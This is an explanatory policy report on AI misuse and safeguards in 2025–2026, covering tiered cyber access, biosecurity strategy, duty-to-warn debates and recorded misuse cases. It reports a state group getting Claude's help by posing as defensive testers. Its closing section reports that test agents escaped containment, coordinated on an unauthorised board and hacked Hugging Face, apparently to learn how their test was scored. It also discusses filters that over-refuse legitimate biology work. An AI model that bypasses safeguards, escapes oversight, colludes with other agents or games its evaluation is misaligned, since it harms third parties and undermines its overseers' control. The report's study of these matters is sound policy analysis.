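Companies have gone further in giving different customers different access for cybersecurity than for biology. Defenders have to find the same flaws as intruders, and far more people guard computer systems than study dangerous viruses. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let any user look for flaws in software, though not develop ways to exploit them. It estimated that users of its programming tool would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction came from the rule change, so it does not mean that the filter became 60 per cent more accurate.

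Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of vetted access on 6 October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who qualifies for each:

- **Defense Access** is for people who investigate attacks and examine malicious software, including some individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
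- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test defences by simulating attacks on systems they have permission to test.
- **Specialized Access** is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and aircraft controls, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

Anthropic measured the difference by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated attacks, each of which it attempted five times.

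| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model was the same in every row, so the safeguards account for nearly all of the difference. Without them, it could complete about two-thirds of the attacks, which makes careful vetting of users important. The test did not measure how often the filters block honest defensive work, because every task was an attack, or how well they resist someone trying to get round them. Anthropic had separately commissioned tests of that resistance for Fable 5.1 and reported no evidence of a jailbreak of the most serious kind.

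Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's vetted partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. The number of flaws they can now repair is a strong argument against keeping such a model from everyone, but a criminal with the same access might find similar flaws. Independent researchers may resent the rules on access to such a useful model. At first Anthropic did not accept individuals for Red Team Access, however good their work, and organisations could wait a few weeks for a decision.

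OpenAI also restricted features rather than withholding a whole model. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had rated that high. It began the release two days later. The version for general users refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

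By contrast, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower risk category of its separate framework for complying with the law, even though the model had the strongest cyber abilities of any the company had released. The two companies use different scales, so these ratings cannot show which model was more dangerous. Both companies gave everyone a restricted product and gave a vetted minority something closer to the full model. OpenAI released its model publicly despite giving it the highest rating. That is consistent with its policy, which bases release decisions on whether the safeguards are good enough, but it relies heavily on filters that both companies expect to keep repairing.

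### RAND's layered strategy

Nobody has built a filter that always works, and open-weight models may have none. In August 2026 RAND (2026) announced a strategy, led by Guerra, that assumes some attackers will get help from a model and tries to stop them elsewhere. It recommends nine measures:

- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open-weight models and vetted access to sensitive systems.
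- One expands screening of the materials that people could use to make biological weapons, and of the customers who order them.
- Two detect misuse by monitoring the use of AI models as it happens and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- Three discourage attacks through early warning of an outbreak, the ability to trace its source, and a rapid response.

Restrictions on information and materials may stop a lone attacker but not a state. The risk of being identified, or of a quick response making the attack fail, might deter a state instead. Guerra's team also argues that several signs that look harmless separately may form a clear warning together. For example, an AI company might see odd questions while a DNA supplier sees an odd order, and neither would know what the other had seen.

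Sharing this information would address a weakness in account monitoring, but it would also extend surveillance. As with classifiers, most people who set off a warning would be innocent. If one company blocked a scientist's question by mistake, a supplier might then delay her order. The system would therefore need a way for people to correct false warnings.

Layered barriers also stop fewer attackers than they would if they were independent, because an attacker skilled enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next. Four independent barriers that each stopped half of all attackers would let through only one in 16, so the true proportion would be higher. RAND also warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

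Screening DNA orders is the most developed of these ideas. Hindustan Times reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking the American government to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and keep records of them. Congress had not passed such a law when the report appeared in autumn 2026. The AI companies have an interest in a rule that puts duties on DNA suppliers rather than on themselves, though that does not weaken the case for screening.

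### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will use AI to defend against disease. Its first projects will be to detect biological threats earlier and to develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Both belong to the part of RAND's strategy that begins after prevention has failed. Because they would also help against natural epidemics, the lab is easier to justify than a measure whose value depends entirely on how likely an attack is.

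The UK government is contributing £100 million to an AI biosecurity lab. OpenAI has promised another £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, describes the lab as part of the government's habit of creating new bodies outside existing departments to study and use AI. According to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will also work with universities and public-sector organisations.

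Up to two-thirds of the lab's announced support therefore comes from two companies whose models are part of the reason for creating it. Much of it is credit that the lab can spend only on their products. Vetted access to the best models may be worth more to its scientists than the same amount in cash, especially while the public versions refuse so many biology questions. But the lab will find it harder to criticise a company's safeguards or change suppliers if its research depends on that company's permission.

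## Recorded misuse and the harms left out, 2025 and 2026

AI companies chose their threat categories and the matching safeguards before they had much evidence of how malicious people used AI models. Some of that evidence appeared in 2025 and 2026, in criminal investigations, interviews with former fighters and the companies' own records. It raises the question of how many attacks would have failed, or never begun, without the instructions. The Justice Department could not answer the same question about bomb manuals in 1997.

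### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing the attack. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first case he knew of in the United States where someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

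On 17 May that year Guy Bartkus blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Federal prosecutors said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. They also charged Daniel Park with sending him large amounts of a chemical used in bombs. The FBI said Park had a recipe similar to the one used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Bartkus therefore had a human supplier and probably had access to a design that had circulated for 30 years.

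Chat records are better evidence than possession of a manual, because investigators can see what a person asked, when he asked it and what answer he got. But the records do not show what he would have done without the answer. Livelsberger had served in the military for years and could have used a search engine, and his bomb did little damage beyond the vehicle. In Palm Springs, the chemical seems to have mattered more than the advice. Livelsberger, Bartkus and Park all died before trial, so no court examined what the chatbots had contributed.

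A plot in India came closer to the weapons that companies worry about. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes a doctor from Hyderabad whom police in Gujarat arrested in November 2025 on suspicion of trying to make ricin for an affiliate of Islamic State. According to a private intelligence assessment cited in the paper, he had used search engines and at least one AI chatbot to look for materials and suppliers, but had not produced the toxin despite his medical training, makeshift laboratory and direction from a foreign contact. The paper also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. The chatbot evidently did not remove the obstacle that had stopped the others, though police may have arrested him before it could.

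### Boko Haram

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian government since 2009. She based it on 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that both main factions had used chatbots for help with weapons, planning, secrecy and reviewing missions afterwards. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Researchers had thought that jihadists were slow to adopt AI and used it mostly for propaganda.

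ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that the groups had specialised units for AI and trained people to use it.

One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Dario Amodei had compared this kind of help with mistakes to technical support. It may matter more to a bomb-maker than to most people, because his mistakes can be fatal. If the fighter was right, chatbots kept some skilled members alive and reduced the number of failed devices.

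But Boko Haram had been bombing markets, churches and government buildings for about a decade before ChatGPT existed. Interviews cannot show how many of its later attacks depended on AI, and former members may overestimate a tool that impressed them. A better test would compare how often devices failed before and after a unit began using chatbots, or between units that did and did not use them. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* presents the evidence as existing violence becoming more efficient, with no new kinds emerging, which seems the most reasonable reading so far.

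Greater efficiency can still lead to many deaths in a war that has killed tens of thousands of people. But a roadside bomb is not a CBRN weapon, so it would not count towards any weapons threshold that AI companies have published. Boko Haram has also killed most of its victims in attacks far too small to meet OpenAI's test for severe harm.

### What Anthropic found in biology

Police and academics usually learn about misuse after an attack, or after somebody leaves a violent group, but AI companies can sometimes see it happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases, which Anthropic believes are the first such evidence that any private company has published.

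In one case, a service gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not operate. One of them wanted help with a grant application for research, to be done at a military institute, that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, and the service's developer then arranged for another company's model to handle questions that Claude would refuse. If that model's answers were nearly as good, blocking the requests did little to reduce the danger.

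In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited him to weaker ones, which the company judged gave him mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The remaining cases involved pox viruses, animal venoms and redesigned toxins. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through by design, because the company built them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to assess specialists' original research.

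Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable dual-use potential. News coverage partly lost this distinction. For example, a CNN story carried by Scripps News described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity.

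Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists in the five cases intended harm. If misuse means intended harm, none of the cases clearly qualifies. The company banned several of the accounts for using Claude from a prohibited region, which is much easier to prove than a weapons programme.

Anthropic answers that good intentions prove little, citing Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. It adds that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated people, since a skilled adversary would make his requests look harmless. Both points are true, but together they make it very hard for a scientist to clear himself of suspicion. If a clever attacker would ask an innocent-looking question, the question is hardly evidence either way, and the judgement has to rest on who employs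 the scientist and where. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States openly studied a similar problem in bird flu, and two leading journals published their results.

There is also little sign that Claude changed what these scientists could do. They already had training, institutional affiliations and, in some cases, access to high-containment laboratories. One user drafted a complete grant application with Claude in about an hour. That could save a research group weeks of writing, but it does not show that an experiment will work. Anthropic said the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude".

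### The people who asked ChatGPT

The scientists in Anthropic's cases were experts with an unclear purpose, but in July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on ordinary ChatGPT users who had asked for help with poisons and biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of users had done so since the previous summer. Business Today adds that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests. Some users still received step-by-step answers that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

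The newspaper also reported that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees were still finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. Health researchers did lose access when Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5.

An answer that a student can follow may still be wrong, as many of the answers in the Active Site laboratory trial were, and the press accounts do not describe anyone making a weapon. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so a few hundred is roughly one in a million. Some of them were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the filters. But the count includes only people whose requests came to OpenAI's attention, and one dangerous user would be a serious concern even if most were harmless.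 The figures show that some people want this information and that the safeguards sometimes failed, but they are not an estimate of how many people want to carry out an attack.

### Espionage and extortion

The record is much stronger for cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. The attackers got Claude to help by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude also produced false results, such as passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

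AI can do a large share of the work in an attack without greatly changing the outcome. A state with skilled hackers could have attacked the same organisations by hand, so the model may mainly have saved it labour and let it attack more targets at once. The uplift is greater for people who could not have hired skilled hackers. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. One affiliate then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

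Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, however, examined more than 100 million posts on criminal forums and found less cause for alarm. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* reports that criminals were experimenting with AI, but a lack of technical skill limited what they achieved. CoinGeek adds that the researchers looked for the AI-run extortion Anthropic had described in August 2025 and did not see it across the wider criminal underground.

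These findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they show what a capable attacker can do with a model, not how common such attacks are. Forum posts are better evidence about ordinary criminals, but successful criminals have little reason to explain their methods in public, and posts soon go out of date as models change. Probably a minority of attackers gained a great deal while most gained little, and that minority may be enough to do serious harm.

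### When to tell the police

OpenAI suspended the people who had asked about biological weapons but did not notify the authorities, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database. The company was already facing criticism for its silence about a different user.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees knew about it and some wanted to contact the police, according to Bélisle-Pipon (2026) in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure*. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

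O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, told the Canadian government that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before a referral. OpenAI had since relaxed the rule, because a user might not mention the target, method and date of an attack in a chat. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. After the police named the killer, the company discovered that she had opened a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

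In these accounts, the conversations matter because they gave OpenAI a warning. The dispute is therefore about whether a company that happens to learn of a danger must act on it, as a therapist sometimes must. The accounts don't treat the conversations as instruction that the killer needed, so the case has little to do with uplift.

Lior (2026), in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, explains the legal precedent for a duty to warn. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who has good reason to believe a client seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lior points out that AI companies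 have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists, which makes a duty to warn easier to justify. But their moderators are not clinicians, and the companies have hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's dozens of patients.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, supports a law requiring companies to report clear threats, with an independent expert panel to decide difficult cases. It concedes that such a law might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

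In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab opposes a mandatory duty to report threats. Police and mental-health workers already knew a good deal about Van Rootselaar, including that there were concerns about firearms, while OpenAI had only her chats. People write an enormous amount of violent fiction and angry exaggeration to chatbots, and a company that faced penalties for missing a threat would report far too much of it. Diab thinks an independent panel would not solve the privacy problem, because somebody would still have to monitor and interpret private conversations. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with police and health experts.

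The most important question here is probably how well reviewers can tell a threat from a story, and there is little public evidence on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software flags 10,000 accounts a year and ten of the users are planning an attack. If the company reported every account, the police would receive 1,000 reports for each real plot. If reviewers could dismiss 99 per cent of the harmless users and still recognise eight of the ten plotters, the police would receive about 108 reports, which they could investigate. If the reviewers were only slightly better than chance, the company would have to either send the police far more reports than they could investigate or miss most of the plots.

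OpenAI had been referring 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another *Wall Street Journal* report. Staff had pressed for more referrals, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy. So few referrals protect privacy well, but for a company of OpenAI's size they suggest a very strict rule about which cases to refer.

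A requirement that violence be imminent works especially badly for mass-casualty weapons. A shooting can follow within hours of a decision, but a biological plot would take months, and most of the chances to stop it would come before anyone could call the attack imminent. American courts do not require imminence when a teacher knowingly helps a pupil commit a crime. A reporting rule could likewise drop the requirement for a user who has clearly tried to obtain a weapon capable of mass murder, but keep it for angry talk.

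Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats when Altman apologised, and The Next Web (2026) noted that all of OpenAI's changes were voluntary. In June the government introduced an online safety bill. It would require chatbot services to be open about their thresholds for reporting users who intend to harm themselves or others, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026). Outsiders could then criticise a threshold before a tragedy, even if the company still chose it.

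### Fraud, fakes and surveillance

Most recorded misuse does not involve weapons. *Generative AI Misuse*, a 2024 paper by Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classified about 200 incidents that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common tactics involved faking a person's face, voice or identity, and the most common aims were to influence public opinion and to make money. Few of the people responsible needed much technical skill. News reports are a biased sample because they favor misuse that is meant to be seen, such as a faked video of a politician, and can miss secret weapons projects. Still, the study showed harms the public was already experiencing while companies were writing thresholds for AI that could help cause a pandemic.

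Anthropic found that a Chinese company had used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that claimed all their members were human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personalities exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to about 94 messages per person. The company hired real people for video calls. Users bought credits to keep the conversations going, and some told the software about serious illness or distress. The Malicious Use report predicted in 2018 that AI would let fraudsters hold personal conversations with thousands of victims at once.

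In a case from Mali, a subscriber who was probably a consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude to help build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The system could identify callers by voice and produce a file on any phone number. At the subscriber's request, the part that wrote these files omitted the check for a court order that Malian law requires. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not shut down the finished system, which runs on local computers with other models.

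The best-known case involving sexual imagery is that of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including thousands that appeared to show children. The group defined "sexualised" broadly, but even a small fraction of those images would mean far more victims than any chatbot-assisted bombing has had.

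The risk from persuasion has also become harder to dismiss since OpenAI dropped it from its tracked categories in April 2025. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence than survey answers because people had to give something up, and they are also close to what a fraudster wants. These results are still far from OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion, but they weaken the case for not tracking persuasion at all.

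### The case against a weapons focus

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and think that inequality, mass surveillance and declining trust would then matter more than sudden catastrophes. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model, because the model lacks the necessary context, such as whether a request for a persuasive email comes from a salesman or a thief. They would put more of the defence where the harm occurs, for example in email filters.

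The dating app case supports safeguards outside the AI conversation. Anthropic found that each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the payments nor the deception. The same reasoning favours screening DNA orders in biology. However, a society may have no second chance to stop a contagious disease, whereas people can still delete a fraudulent email that gets past a filter or report it to their bank.

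In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that attention to hypothetical CBRN weapons has distracted policymakers from existing military uses of AI, especially surveillance and target selection. They discuss systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. They also warn that commercial models contain personal data that armies could exploit, and that an enemy could tamper with the public data the models depend on. They recommend keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

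A definition of misuse that requires the user to defy the developer excludes an army using a product as its maker intended. Company thresholds do not fill this gap, because they mostly measure how much a model helps outsiders. Anthropic has also described six cases involving conventional weapons, including a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket and returned within hours to find out why it had apparently failed. The company has since added filters for explosives and weapons development, but its thresholds still cover only chemical and biological weapons.

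It is less clear that attention to CBRN weapons has caused this neglect. The team that found the biological cases also found the fraud, surveillance and missile cases, so at least some of the work on catastrophic misuse helps with more common kinds. But a biology filter does not protect someone who has paid to talk to a fake romantic partner. The difference is clearest in release decisions, where a company may delay a model or restrict it for months because of pandemic risk, but no comparable rule applies when evidence shows that a model is very good at fraud.

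### Acting before the evidence arrives

People who defend the emphasis on weapons reply that companies can observe fraud, improve their filters and compensate victims, but cannot learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that kills millions. Some also think the danger is close. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, told the *Financial Times* (in an article carried by *The Irish Times*) that he and his colleagues anticipated a major disruption or even "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident" within a year.

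This reply justifies taking some precautions before anyone has proved uplift, but how many depends on the probability of an attack. If an attack would kill a million people, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 means 100 expected deaths a year, and a yearly chance of one in 100 million means one expected death a century. The recorded cases are compatible with either probability. Twenty years without an attack would be very likely under both, so the absence of an attack is not enough to tell which is right.

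Irreversibility is also a weaker distinction than defenders of the weapons focus suggest. A victim of faked sexual images cannot recall them, and people in Mali cannot rely on Anthropic to remove the surveillance system it found. A plague is different because one event could kill so many people. The thresholds in company policies and Californian law capture this by counting harm per incident or per severe outcome, but this leaves out common harms. Suppose each of the 25,000 people on the dating apps lost $50, an invented figure. The total would be $1.25 million. It would take 800 such operations to reach the $1 billion in California's law, and the law would not add them together.

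A sensible policy would use different rules for the two kinds of harm. For fraud, sexual images and surveillance, there is already enough evidence to set targets, such as a maximum time for closing a fraudulent network, and check whether companies meet them. For biological weapons, companies and governments have to act on weak evidence, so they should prefer measures that are cheap or useful in any case, such as DNA screening and faster vaccines. The possibility of a catastrophe is not enough to justify a filter that blocks most biologists.

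### An attack that no user requested

The most serious AI incident of 2026 had no malicious user, so it fits neither side of this argument. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 took part in the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to discover how the test was scored.

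Shah and colleagues classify an incident as misuse only if a user acts against the developer's wishes, so this was not misuse in their scheme. Misalignment fits better, because the agents attacked a target that OpenAI had not chosen. But OpenAI had set them to work on hacking and had failed to contain them, so it was also partly an accident.

State attorneys general (2026) blamed OpenAI for the break-in. In a letter of 4 August, they called it the company's "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and cited the company's inability to control its products. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. On this view, it matters little whether a customer, an employee or nobody wanted the attack, because the company built the agents and ran the test.

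Most safeguards against misuse are designed to stop dangerous customers. Refusals, account monitoring, vetted access and reports to the police would have been useless here, because no customer was involved. Capability thresholds are more helpful. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity applies even without a malicious user and requires safeguards during development, when this attack happened. California's law also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, but only if they do enough damage to count as catastrophic.

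It may be hard to tell from outside whether a person is directing an attack. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and Claude did most of the rest. At Hugging Face, software chose the target and carried out the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and investigators could reasonably have been looking for a criminal until 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out.
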